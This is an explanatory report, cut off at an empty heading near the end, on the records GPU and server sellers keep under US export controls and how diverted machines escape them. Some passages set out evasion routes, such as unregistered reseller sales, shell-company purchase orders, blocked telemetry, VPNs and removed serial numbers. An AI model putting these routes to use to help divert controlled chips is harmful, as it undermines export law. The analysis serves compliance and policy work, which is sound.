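# Customer records kept by GPU workstation builders, server makers and resellers, and how server diversion tested them

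## How GPU workstations and servers are sold, and what export law asks of the sellers

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations at once, and AI developers train and run most of their models on GPUs. The Californian company Nvidia designs most of these chips. Someone who needs only a few can buy a GPU workstation, which is a desktop machine with one to four GPU cards, or a server, which is a rack-mounted machine that commonly holds eight. Each sale leaves the seller with records, including an order, an invoice, a delivery address, sometimes a statement of the machine's intended use, and perhaps later a repair request.

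Sellers keep customer records mainly to collect payment, honour warranties and answer the tax authorities. Export control gave these records a further use. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began to require licences for sending advanced AI chips, and machines that contain them, to China. It later extended the requirement to other countries. From 2023 onwards a series of cases became public in which servers sold to one declared buyer went, or allegedly went, to another. Sending a machine to a user or country other than the declared one, without the required licence, is called diversion. Anyone who wants to trace a diverted machine, or find out who owns a small number of GPUs, has to begin with the sellers' files. What those files contain depends on how many firms stood between Nvidia and the user, and on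 what the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, require each firm to ask.

### From Nvidia to the user

Nvidia usually leaves it to other companies to sell finished servers to the people who use them. For a server with eight GPUs, it sells the chips, already mounted on a single board, to a server maker (OEM) such as Dell, HPE, Lenovo or Supermicro. The maker or its contract factory adds processors, memory, network cards, cooling and a case. Nvidia's invoice for the board names the server maker. Nvidia's sales staff talk to large users directly, so they may well know who the eventual customer is for a big order, but they don't need to know this to sell the board.

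In a direct sale, the user orders from the server maker, which learns the buyer's name, billing address and delivery address. If the contract includes installation, the maker's technicians also see the room where the machine is installed. No other kind of sale gives a server maker better knowledge of the user. But the buyer may be a cloud company that rents out computing time, in which case the GPUs are used by its customers, whom the server maker never meets.

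Smaller orders more often pass through a distributor and a value-added reseller. The distributor buys from many makers, holds stock, and sells to resellers on credit. The reseller deals with the user, configures the machine and may install it. The reseller therefore learns the user's name and something about the machine's purpose. The distributor knows the reseller, and also the delivery address if it ships straight to the site. The server maker may know only the distributor. It learns more if the user later asks for warranty service, or if the reseller registers the deal by telling the maker about the planned sale and its end user in return for better terms. When a reseller buys for stock, there is no end user yet for the distributor or maker to record.

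A GPU workstation usually comes from a smaller firm. Nvidia sells its workstation cards through board partners and distributors. A builder buys the cards and other parts and assembles the machine after a customer orders it, often online. The builder has the customer's name, payment details and delivery address. The distributor that supplied the card knows the builder but usually knows nothing about the customer. Nvidia knows the distributor, and may know the builder if it belongs to Nvidia's partner programme. Retailers also sell many of the same cards separately, and owners resell whole machines second-hand, but firms further up the supply chain get no record of these sales.

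### Buyer, consignee and end user

BIS's *Part 748*, the part of the EAR on licence applications, separately defines the parties who buy, handle and receive an export, because they are often different people. The purchaser is the person abroad who enters into the transaction to buy the item. An intermediate consignee, typically a forwarder or a bank, takes possession along the way as an agent. The ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad who receives the goods, and the end user is the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses them. One company can be purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user at once, but a forwarding agent cannot be the ultimate consignee or the end user.

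Suppose a trading company in Kuala Lumpur buys a server and has a forwarder collect it at the port. The forwarder delivers it to a hosting company, and a drug-research firm runs it there. The trading company is the purchaser, the forwarder is the intermediate consignee, the hosting company is the ultimate consignee, and the drug-research firm is the end user. A seller who records only "customer" and "ship to" has listed the trading company and the forwarder but missed the hosting company and the drug-research firm, the two parties that matter for finding the machine.

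All of these parties are abroad. An American company that buys a machine in Ohio and ships it overseas six months later has none of these roles in the original sale. It is a domestic customer until it ships the machine, when it becomes an exporter with an exporter's duties.

### The records and their holders

The main record types differ in who has them at least as much as in what they contain.

| Record | What it usually names | Who holds it | Position under the EAR |
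|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order and invoice | Buyer, billing and delivery addresses, model, quantity, price | Each seller in the chain, for its own sale only | Five-year retention where the sale belongs to an export |
| End-use certificate | End user, place and purpose, with a promise not to pass the machine on unlawfully | The seller who asked for it; BIS, if it accompanies a licence application or BIS demands it | Compulsory with some licence applications, otherwise advised |
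| Packing list and waybill | Consignee, delivery address, sometimes serial numbers | Shipper, forwarder, carrier | Five-year retention for exports |
| US electronic export filing | Exporter, consignees, destination, value, classification | The filer and the Census Bureau | Required for most exports from the US above a low value |
| Import declaration | Importer, goods, declared value | Importer and the customs service of the destination | Outside the EAR; local law applies |
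| Service record | Serial number, contact person, fault, often the site | The server maker or builder who gives the warranty | No general duty to create one |

Manufacturers assemble a large share of AI servers in Taiwan and elsewhere outside the United States. When such a server ships from Taiwan to Singapore, nobody makes a US export filing, because nothing has left the US. The EAR still apply to the shipment under the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. But the seller and the Taiwanese and Singaporean customs services hold the records.

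### Which machines the rules control

BIS sorts goods by Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. Machines with encryption functions, including most modern servers, fall under numbers ending in ".z". BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives 5A992.z as its example for servers.

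Whether a chip is controlled depends partly on its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, using whichever number format gives the highest result. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is controlled whatever use its maker sells it for. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 is controlled only if its maker designed or markets it for data centres and it has enough performance per square millimetre.

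Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 15,800. For the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a workstation card, Nvidia advertises 4,000 trillion four-bit operations per second, which assumes the chip can skip half the multiplications. The rule does not allow for skipping, so the card's TPP is 2,000 times 4, or 8,000, and it is controlled. The RTX 5090, a gaming card that many builders put into workstations, is also controlled, with a TPP of about 6,700. The RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell with 48 gigabytes of memory has a TPP of about 4,100 and is not controlled as long as it counts as a workstation product rather than a data-centre one. A small builder may therefore sell both controlled and uncontrolled cards.

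The performance limit also applies to each chip separately. A workstation with four RTX PRO 5000 cards has a combined TPP of about 16,500, slightly more than one H100, but the advanced-chip controls don't cover it because no single chip reaches the limit. Those controls therefore give a builder no reason to ask who is buying it, although embargoes and lists of barred parties still apply. BIS can also require a licence for chips below the limits by sending a letter to a particular company, as it did in April 2025 for sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit beneath them.

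Whether a controlled machine needs a licence depends on its destination and recipient. BIS puts countries into groups. D:5 holds the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, while D:1 and D:4 hold others that raise security or missile concerns. For most of the period from late 2023 to late 2026, sellers in practice needed a licence to ship to Macau or to any country in those groups, except certain partner countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) restates that they also needed one for any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were in none of the groups. A seller could ship an eight-GPU server there without a licence if the declared buyer and its parent were not Chinese and nothing else about the sale triggered the requirement. Whether the seller had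 to apply therefore depended on the buyer's declaration, which BIS did not see beforehand.

When a seller does need a licence, it must give BIS the names and addresses of all parties, and should include anyone it is unsure about naming. BIS treats the answers as continuing statements of fact, so the applicant must promptly report any material change in the order, even after part of the shipment has gone. A licence obtained without disclosing material facts is void.

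A sale within the United States normally needs no licence because nothing leaves the country, so it is not an export. A builder in Texas who delivers even the largest server on the market to a laboratory in Ohio files nothing with BIS, and the EAR do not require the laboratory to sign anything. However, a seller who knows that the buyer intends to export the machine unlawfully may not go ahead, even though the sale itself is domestic.

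### Screening, inquiry and filing

The EAR forbid certain dealings, such as unlicensed exports to firms on the Entity List (BIS's register of foreign parties that it regards as a security concern), but they set no general procedure for screening. Sellers screen because BIS can fine them even for an unintentional breach, and screening is the only practical way to avoid one. They check the names of the buyer, consignees and end user against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the lists of several US agencies. This check finds only names the government has already listed, so it will not flag a company newly registered to receive one shipment.

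Under the "know your customer" guidance in Supplement No. 3 to Part 732 of the EAR, a seller who sees no red flag may generally rely on what the customer has declared without checking it. A red flag is a fact about the order that does not fit, such as a customer whose business has no use for the product. Once one appears, the seller must look into it and should hold the shipment until it has a satisfactory answer. The seller may not escape this duty by deliberately avoiding the facts. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that a circumstance is highly probable, and the authorities can infer that awareness from such avoidance. BIS repeats in its chip guidance that exporters may not "self-blind" to escape a licence requirement.

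When a machine leaves the United States, the exporter or its agent files an electronic record in the government's Automated Export System. For most destinations, filing is compulsory when goods of one type are worth more than $2,500, so a GPU server always needs a filing and a high-end workstation nearly always does. The filing must name the ultimate consignee and give a code for its type, such as direct consumer, government body or reseller, but it need not name the end user. In a "routed export", the foreign buyer appoints its own US agent to arrange the shipment, so the seller's delivery record may show only a forwarder's warehouse in California or New Jersey.

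### Five years of records

The June 2026 text of BIS's *Part 762* requires anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in an export as principal or agent, including forwarders, to keep records. These include contracts, correspondence, notes, memoranda, financial records and other papers on the transaction that the person made or obtained. They must be kept for five years from the latest of the export, any known re-export or diversion, or any other end to the transaction. A seller who learns in year four that a server was diverted therefore starts a new five-year period. If BIS or another agency asks for a record, the seller may not destroy it without that agency's written permission, even after the retention period ends.

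The Census Bureau's rules on export filings also require exporters, foreign buyers, agents and carriers to keep their shipment documents for five years from the date of export, even though the Bureau has its own copy of the filing, according to CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*. The logistics firm C.H. Robinson says agencies may request filings, shipping documents, invoices, orders, packing lists and correspondence during that time.

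These duties have gaps that make it harder to trace a particular machine. BIS requires exporters to keep the serial number, make and model of certain exported firearms, but it has no such rule for GPUs or servers. A seller that makes a list of their serial numbers must retain it, but need not make one. A company that stores its records as digital images must be able to find a transaction by party, country or document number, but not by serial number. Most warranty certificates are exempt from retention, as are inspection certificates and sales summaries. Sellers also need not keep records of mere inquiries they turn down, unless a prudent exporter would have thought the proposed deal likely to lead to a violation. If five builders turn down a suspicious buyer before a sixth makes the sale, the first five may therefore have no record of the buyer unless they recognised the request as suspicious.

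Sellers keep the records themselves, but BIS officials may inspect and copy them. If a firm in the US refuses, the agency can issue a subpoena. Firms abroad that the EAR require to keep records must also produce them on request, though BIS has fewer means of compelling them. An investigator who already has a name, a date or a shipment can therefore obtain the file, but the system has no central register that a regulator could search for every owner of eight GPUs.

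### The BIS guidance on advanced chips

BIS published its guidance on 13 May 2025 in response to diversion schemes it had identified. The guidance supplemented the general red flags with eleven for advanced chips and the machines that contain them.

The first red flag is a customer's buying history. BIS tells sellers to look again at any customer, domestic or foreign, that received no exports of advanced chips before October 2022, or whose imports rose significantly afterwards. A firm that entered the market just as the controls began may exist because of them. But every AI company founded since then also fits the description, and a seller can check the history only against its own books, so this flag alone does little to separate suspicious customers from legitimate ones.

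Many of the remaining red flags concern addresses. A seller should be wary when the final delivery or installation address is unknown, when the customer will not say where its headquarters or parent company is, or when the end user's address is a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company. Other red flags are an address that matches or closely resembles that of a party on the Consolidated Screening List, and a purchaser's address in a country to which exports need a licence. A home address with no other place of use is a red flag only when the number of chips goes beyond personal use, so it does not flag a researcher with one workstation at home, or someone posing as one.

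BIS also asks whether the buyer makes sense as a business. Red flags include a company with almost no online presence, a company whose English website differs suspiciously from its version in another language, and a consignee, such as a mail centre or freight forwarder, whose trade gives it no reason to receive a large number of AI servers. A data centre receiving the machines should be able to confirm that it has the power, cooling and floor space to run them. A customer that rents out computing power should be able to confirm that its own users are not headquartered in China.

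BIS also recommends seven steps for sales to new customers and to firms that rent out computing power, especially those outside a group of mostly allied countries. The seller should check when the customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its line of business matches the order. Before doing business, it should tell the customer that the goods are subject to US export controls. It should also seek an end-use certificate and a written statement from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. BIS calls it good practice to confirm such statements by a visit or through an independent auditor. Finally, the seller should find out whether the data centre can power more than 10 megawatts of these servers, because sites of that size deserve additional scrutiny. An eight-GPU H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the threshold is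 about a thousand servers, and a fleet of twenty falls far below it.

The certificate BIS suggests gives the customer's name, address, website, line of business and role in the deal (purchaser, consignee or end user), with a copy of the business licence if the customer is new. It states whether the customer will use the machines, hold them in stock, resell them to a named buyer or rent out access. It also names the end user, the places of delivery and installation, and the headquarters of the customer, end user and parent companies. The customer promises to obey the EAR and to pass the same duty on to the next recipient, and an identifiable person signs. BIS suggests listing the items with their control numbers. It does not suggest listing serial numbers, so someone who later inspected the site with the certificate could count the servers in a rack but could not confirm that they were the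 ones sold.

Very little of this is directly binding. BIS describes its list of red flags as non-exhaustive and its certificate as a set of suggestions that need not replace a seller's existing forms. Under BIS's application rules as of May 2026, a signed or official supporting document is required only with certain licence applications, including some for mainland China and Hong Kong, though BIS can demand one for any application. A server shipped to Singapore without a licence therefore needed no certificate.

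Sellers are bound by the ban on proceeding with knowledge of a violation and by the licence requirements, including one for chips or servers that the seller knows will train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China and other embargoed countries. The advice gains legal force through that ban. A seller who asks for a certificate and is refused has, according to BIS, a possible red flag on file, and must then inquire further or risk violating the ban by going ahead. This gives firms a reason to ask fewer questions, because they then collect fewer warnings. The rule against self-blinding is supposed to correct this, but an investigator has to show that the firm deliberately avoided the facts, which is much harder than showing that it ignored an answer in its own files.

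### Rule changes up to December 2026

Some recent rules affect machine sellers less than their titles suggest. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is aimed at the factories that make and package chips. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, issued the same month, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

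The Affiliates Rule extended the Entity List's licence requirements to any company that listed firms own by 50 per cent or more, so sellers would have had to trace ownership as well as match names (International Trade Insights, 2025). It took effect on 29 September 2025, but BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November under a trade deal with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the pause to 10 January 2027. In December 2026, part-ownership by a listed firm is therefore a reason for care but does not by itself require a licence.

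The largest change is the interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips, and the machines built around them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Exporters to those countries must now list the declared end user in an application that officials read before shipment. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

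The same rule also covers rented computing power. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. A data centre in a third country could therefore serve Chinese customers on chips that sellers could not legally ship to them. Sellers now need a licence if they know that the machines will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. To comply, chip exporters and data centres must examine their customers, including indirect ownership, which makes part of the 2025 advice mandatory.

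Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, in one data centre or across several that work as a unit. At about 15,800 per H100, that is roughly 760 chips, or 95 eight-GPU servers. With Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 per chip, it is some 42 servers. A hosting firm with ten such servers could rent all of them to a Chinese company and stay below the threshold.

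## Order, shipping and service records at Dell, HP, Lenovo and Supermicro

Export law leaves server makers considerable freedom over what they ask buyers, so what a maker's files contain depends largely on its own contracts. Dell is a useful example because it sells both GPU workstations and eight-GPU servers, directly and through resellers, and puts many of its contracts online. Dell's *Online Terms Table* (2026) links to reseller terms for most of the countries it covers, including India, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. But distributors buy under individually signed agreements, so the table does not show what Dell requires of the firms that supply many of its resellers.

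### What Dell learns from a sale

In a direct sale, Dell can learn more than the buyer's name and addresses. Buyers in Premier, Dell's online store for business customers, answer questions about their export plans. Dell explains in *Export Compliance*, the page that introduces the questions, that trade rules require it to screen all customers and their intended use of its products. Dell also gives every machine a serial number, called a Service Tag, so it can connect each server it ships to an order. Under the general conditions in Dell's *Import/Export Compliance*, the customer buys for its own internal use and may sell, lease or export the machine only as trade law allows. This condition does not require the customer to report a resale.

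A reseller's main reason for telling Dell who the end user is is financial. A reseller may spend weeks helping a customer plan a purchase, only for Dell's own sales staff or a rival reseller to take the order at a lower price. Deal registration helps protect the reseller against this. Once Dell approves a planned sale, it stops actively pursuing that sale itself and offers the reseller better than standard prices. Dell has to know who the customer is to honor these terms.

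Dell Technologies' *Deal Registration Program Terms and Conditions* (2025) sets the rules for every region except Latin America. A registration must be specific to one location and include the details Dell requests, such as the end user's name and the physical address where it will use the product. The reseller must give the full, correctly spelled company name, describe what it has done to win the sale, such as meeting the customer's decision-makers, and keep dated proof. If a distributor files the registration, it names both the reseller and the end user. Dell must reapprove a deal if its size, product or location changes. An approval lasts 90 days, and Dell normally allows extensions only up to 270 days in total.

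Some sales do not qualify for registration. In the United States and Canada, the minimum is $15,000 for what Dell calls infrastructure, which includes servers, and $20,000 for its "client" products, which include workstations. An eight-GPU server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, well above the minimum. A workstation with one mid-range card often costs less than the minimum, so a laboratory that buys its workstations one at a time through a reseller may never appear in a registration. Refurbished machines and machines that the reseller buys for its own use do not qualify either. Dell also excludes any deal involving a firm outside its partner programme, other than the end user, so a sale through an independent trading company should go unregistered.

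In an unregistered sale, the reseller orders from Dell or a distributor and pays the standard or contract price. Dell learns the shipping address, but that may be the reseller's own warehouse. The end user's name stays in the reseller's files unless Dell has another reason to ask for it, such as the size of the order. Dell Technologies' partner agreement for the United States and Canada says that before accepting certain large orders, the company may ask for evidence that the end user has placed a final and binding order. A letter of intent or a distributor's internal paperwork is not enough.

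Suppose a drug-research company with offices in Pune wants two eight-GPU servers to run in a rented data centre in Mumbai. Dell's files would differ as follows.

| | Direct sale | Registered reseller sale | Unregistered reseller sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer on Dell's invoice | The research company | The reseller or its distributor | The reseller or its distributor |
| End user's name | The research company, as the buyer | The research company, as the reseller declared it | Possibly none |
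| Place of use | Perhaps only the delivery address, in Pune or Mumbai | The Mumbai address, as the reseller declared it | Perhaps only a delivery address, which may be a warehouse |
| Service Tags | Both servers | Both servers | Both servers |
| Evidence that the end user exists | Payment, credit check, contact with sales staff | The reseller's account of its meetings | None, unless Dell asks for it |

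The sale registration is Dell's clearest record of where the servers will run, but the reseller supplies that information, and the registration terms do not require anyone to visit the site. A reseller that intends to divert the servers can leave the sale unregistered, pay a higher price and recover the difference from a buyer who has few other sources. Alternatively, it can register a plausible company as the customer and collect the discount, leaving Dell with a file that looks in order.

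Dell can ask for proof that the reseller sold to the named end user. If the reseller has none, or sold to someone else, Dell may charge list prices, invoice for the difference, suspend the reseller from registration or lower its rank in the partner programme. Dell probably designed these penalties mainly for resellers that get a discount for one customer and sell to another. They are much less of a deterrent to someone who expects to sell a server at a large premium. The proof also consists mostly of documents such as purchase orders and invoices. A shell company set up to receive the servers can issue a genuine purchase order, and the audit would then confirm that the sale took place as declared.

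### Limits on resale, and access to resellers' files

Dell's *Reseller Terms of Sale (India)* (2024) prohibit a reseller from selling outside India, or knowingly doing so through someone else, without Dell's written approval. The reseller may not sell to consumers, distributors or other resellers. It may not hold stock for future sales unless Dell agrees for a specific order, and it must place each order in the country where the end user is located. Dell's *Reseller Terms of Sale* (2024) for the United Kingdom restrict sales outside the territory in the same words.

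Such rules protect Dell's prices by preventing resellers from buying machines where they are cheap and selling them where they are expensive. A reseller that may not hold stock or supply other resellers must also order for a particular end user, so its files should contain a name for every machine. In India, Dell's *Commercial Terms of Sale* also cover business end users who buy through a reseller, so Dell can have contractual terms with a customer whose name it has never recorded.

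Dell can get the end customer's name by asking the reseller. Its terms for India require resellers to keep records of the marketing, sale, delivery and end use of Dell products for ten years. Its partner agreement for the United States and Canada requires records to be kept during the agreement and for five years afterwards. Both periods can run well past the five years that export law generally requires. Dell may audit a reseller at its premises, with access to its records, staff and customers. Dell pays for the audit unless it finds a discrepancy of 5 per cent or more in what the reseller disclosed. The contracts do not show how often Dell uses these rights.

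The record-keeping duty most useful for tracing a particular machine applies only to companies that build Dell hardware into products sold under their own brand, such as medical-imaging systems. Dell's *OEM Terms of Sale* (2025) for the United States and Canada require these companies to keep complete distribution records by end user and serial number for ten years. An investigator who found a serial number could use those records to identify the customer. Dell's Indian terms for ordinary resellers call for "complete" records of sales and deliveries but do not mention serial numbers in that clause.

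Server makers usually cannot see who rents computing power from the cloud providers they supply. Dell's partner agreement for the United States and Canada also requires cloud providers in its programme to report their clients, locations, contract lengths and the capacity used, either every month or when they ask for a quote. Reporting is a condition of the programme's benefits, and a provider that does not want them can stay out and buy as an ordinary customer. Dell may therefore hold a list of participating providers' tenants, which no export rule required before November 2026. Such a list could show a Chinese company renting from a data centre in a third country.

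Dell leaves most export checks to its resellers, who must obtain any licence, screen their customers and pass the same terms on to the end user. In *Trade Compliance Programs* (2019), a set of answers for partners, Dell EMC likewise expects them to look for red flags themselves. The reseller is well placed to do this because it has met the customer, but it loses its margin on the sale if it finds a problem. In India, resellers must tell Dell about any government action or communication they learn of that concerns trade compliance for its products. Dell may therefore first learn that a server was diverted when a reseller reports a letter from an investigator.

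### What the other makers ask for

Hewlett-Packard split in 2015 into HP Inc., which sells PCs and workstations, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers. HPE allows longer sales chains than Dell's Indian terms do. Under *Partner Authorization*, an HPE contract clause on Law Insider, a website that collects contract language, a "Tier-2" partner buys from a "Tier-1" partner and resells to end users in its territory. If HPE also authorises the Tier-2 partner as a sub-distributor, that partner may supply other resellers, so three firms can stand between HPE and the user.

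To deal with the added distance, HPE requires a sub-distributor to obtain its reseller's records for every sale to an end user, including documents that show where each product went. Law Insider's *Required Capabilities* reproduces this clause. HPE can therefore ask a firm it has authorised for the records instead of searching for a small reseller it has never dealt with. But the clause does not require the sub-distributor to send them automatically, so HPE still has to suspect something before it learns the end user's name.

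Another HPE clause comes closer to requiring a register of machines. The partner must record the model, serial number and installed location of each product, and report them when HPE reasonably asks. The version in Law Insider's *Common use of Audit and Reporting Clause in Contracts* also requires the partner to be able to prove that it has not transferred ownership. The clause evidently concerns partners who keep the machines, perhaps to provide a service with them, and not those who resell them. Still, it shows that a server maker can require serial numbers and locations by contract when it has a commercial interest in knowing them.

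Much less is clear about HP Inc. and Lenovo. HP's resale agreement with its American partners (HP, 2013) left the detailed duties to attached terms, and it is too old to show what HP Inc. now requires of workstation resellers. Lenovo makes workstations and servers and also sells through partners. It is unclear whether either company now requires a stated place of use or ten years of records.

Supermicro's standard terms require far less of buyers than Dell's reseller terms do. The terms, on Supermicro's web page *Use of This Site*, require buyers to obey export law and to sign export documents if Supermicro requests them. Buyers do not have to name the end user, keep records of resale or submit to an audit. Supermicro does require its suppliers of parts and services to keep records for at least seven years and open them to inspection. Large customers and resellers may well sign separate agreements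 with stricter conditions, so the standard terms may not be all that applied to a particular sale.

Supermicro sells "ex works" by default, which means that its responsibility for delivery ends when it makes the goods available to the carrier at its own facility. The buyer can send its own carrier, so Supermicro's proof of delivery may show only that a truck collected the servers. Dell is more cautious. To export on ex-works terms, its partners in the United States and Canada need written approval from a sales vice-president or someone more senior, and must sign an additional agreement. A maker that arranges the transport itself at least has a carrier's record of the address where the servers arrived.

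A company's standard terms are not a reliable guide to how strictly it checks its buyers, because it may not enforce them or may make checks outside them. In a letter from its chief executive, Supermicro (2026) called its compliance programme robust and said the schemes alleged against three people associated with the company had deceived its compliance team.

### Records made after delivery

An order file records only what people intended before the machine arrived. Records from later years can show where the machine actually is, because a user who wants something from the maker, such as a repair, has to identify the machine.

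A reseller that buys a Dell server may transfer ownership of its Service Tag to the end user. Without a proper transfer, the end user cannot get support from Dell, so an honest customer has a reason to identify itself even after an unregistered sale. The transfer can fill the gap in Dell's records by showing who claims to own the server and whatever address the new owner supplies. But the server runs just as well without a transfer. A missing transfer may mean diversion, a careless reseller, or a customer that has its own technicians and never expected to call Dell.

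An on-site repair gives the maker a good record of a server's location, because the technician needs a street address and has to find the machine there. A courier delivery of a spare part is weaker evidence, because the address may belong to an office or a reseller. The support contract may also name someone other than the end user. Under HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise Packaged Support Services Terms*, the customer can be either the end user or an HPE partner acting for its end users. When a partner holds the contract, the maker may deal with that partner for years and learn the site only when it sends someone there.

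Dell links support to the country of sale. If an Indian reseller takes a machine out of the country to which Dell delivered it, Dell may provide less service there or none. Dell also accepts no warranty obligation for equipment moved from its installation site without its consent. A company relocating its servers from Mumbai to Chennai therefore has a reason to tell Dell. Someone who has unlawfully sent servers to China has a strong reason to hide the move and little warranty coverage to lose, because Dell may already limit or refuse service there.

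The absence of support requests is informative only for larger fleets. If one GPU in twenty needs attention in a given year and failures are independent, a single server with eight GPUs has about a 66 per cent chance of getting through the year without a request. Twenty such servers, with 160 GPUs, should produce about eight requests, and the chance of none is less than one in a thousand. A maker could reasonably ask why a customer with twenty servers had never called. It is normal for a customer with one or two servers not to call, and fleets of that size are also the hardest to find by other means.

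When a maker's technicians install a server, they can match its serial number to the room where it stands. HPE provides its GreenLake systems as a service and has them installed at the customer's site or in a shared data centre, so the location is agreed from the start. For ordinary sales, installation by the maker is optional. Dell Technologies' *Red Flags Job Aid for Channel Partners* lists two warning signs: a customer who declines routine installation, training or maintenance, and one who gives a freight forwarder as the final destination. The first also applies to many universities and hosting companies, which employ people to install servers. A visit proves only that the server was there that day, since the buyer could ship it elsewhere a month later.

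**Remote management and support software.** Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators check temperatures, restart the machine or update its firmware remotely. Dell's is called iDRAC, HPE's iLO and Lenovo's XClarity Controller. By itself, the controller sends its readings to the owner's administrators, not the maker. The maker receives data if the owner connects the machine to the maker's support service, which can then open a repair case automatically when a part fails.

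Dell's Indian terms allow it to collect "system data" about the configuration, operation, performance and use of its products, but not the data that customers process on them. Resellers must tell end users about this collection. Dell also has a telemetry provision for consumers, for instance in its *Consumer Terms and Conditions of Sale* for Singapore. The Indian terms don't list location, but Dell could estimate it from the network address that sent the data, which usually indicates a country and often a city. If a server registered for use in Mumbai began to report from Shenzhen, Dell would have a strong lead even if no one had contacted support.

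The owner can easily stop a server from sending telemetry. Dell warns that disabling it may disrupt or disable the product or service, which implies that users can disable it. Many data centres keep their management networks off the internet for sound security reasons, and a server on such a network sends the maker nothing. The network address can also mislead, because a company may route traffic from several sites through one gateway, and a virtual private network can make a server in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. Dell's terms also distinguish data that identifies a customer from anonymised data, which could not help anyone find a server.

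Telemetry is therefore better at confirming the location of machines whose owners have nothing to hide. A regulator could still set those machines aside and concentrate on the rest, but the rest would include machines at every bank, hospital and defence contractor with an isolated network.

### Nvidia's support argument and China's repair shops

All of these later records depend on users needing the maker or its authorised partners. An Nvidia spokesperson said in July 2025 that only the company and its authorised partners could provide the service and support customers need, and that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and technical support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". If this were right, the owner of a diverted server would soon have to contact an authorised firm, which would reveal the machine, or let it fall out of use.

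The statement appears in BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report that gives good reason to doubt it. Two repair firms in Shenzhen said around a dozen small companies in China were repairing advanced Nvidia chips. Both said they worked mostly on H100s, along with A100s and other models. One had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before it moved into AI chips in late 2024. It became busy enough to set up a separate company, which handles up to 500 AI chips a month. The new company's advertising shows a room with space for 256 servers, where it recreates a customer's data centre to test repairs. The other firm switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025 and can handle up to 200 a month.

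Their work includes running software tests, repairing fans, diagnosing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. The first firm charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, and the second charges about a tenth of the GPU's original price. People in the industry say a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. At the second firm's rate, repairs would cost an owner about 2 to 5 per cent of the purchase price a year. That is a real expense, especially since customers elsewhere usually get free replacements during a three-year warranty, but it is far too small to make the machine uneconomic.

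The H100 repairs are also evidence of diversion. The United States restricted the H100 for China before Nvidia launched it, so a Chinese repair shop should rarely see one. The A100 repairs are weaker evidence, because Nvidia had sold the A100 for more than two years before the restriction, and many of those under repair may have entered China legally.

The figures come from unnamed people at two businesses that gain from appearing busy, and they describe how many chips the firms can repair, not how many they have repaired. Reuters does not appear to have counted the chips itself. Even if the true number were a fifth of the combined 700 a month, the two firms would still repair nearly 1,700 AI chips a year without Nvidia's help. The report mainly concerns the H100 and A100. Small shops may find it harder to service Nvidia's newer liquid-cooled systems, in which dozens of GPUs share one rack,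 so Nvidia's argument could be stronger for those systems.

Nvidia's argument holds in a narrower form. Because the company cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, their owners pay more and probably wait longer for repairs, and some may give up on machines that an authorised engineer could have saved. But none of this brings owners into contact with the maker. Diverted machines are therefore the most likely to be missing from Dell's or Nvidia's service files, because their owners can get repairs elsewhere. A regulator who searched those files for suspicious requests would find the owners who had been careless or unlucky.

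The files are more useful when a search starts from the machine. If an investigator obtained the Service Tag of a server in a Shenzhen workshop, Dell could look up the order, the delivery address, the reseller and any registered end user. Tracing a loose GPU by its serial number would take longer, because Nvidia could identify only the server maker or distributor it had supplied, and that firm would need its own record of which GPU went into which machine. Both searches require a legible number. Dell's warranty excludes equipment with altered or removed identification marks, and anyone who resells a diverted server has good reason to remove them.

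## What small builders, resellers and Nvidia's partner network ask of buyers

Dell can offer a reseller discounts, or threaten it with an audit, to learn who will use a server. Smaller sellers have less to bargain with, and much of what they know about a buyer's plans comes from forms, which are not standardized. xByte and Uvation, two firms that sell Nvidia hardware, mainly collect promises. ASUS, a Taiwanese maker of computers and servers, does the same in the certificate it attaches to its distributor contracts. EMARQUE, a reseller in Malaysia, asks for facts about the project and later for documents to support them.

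### Forms that collect promises

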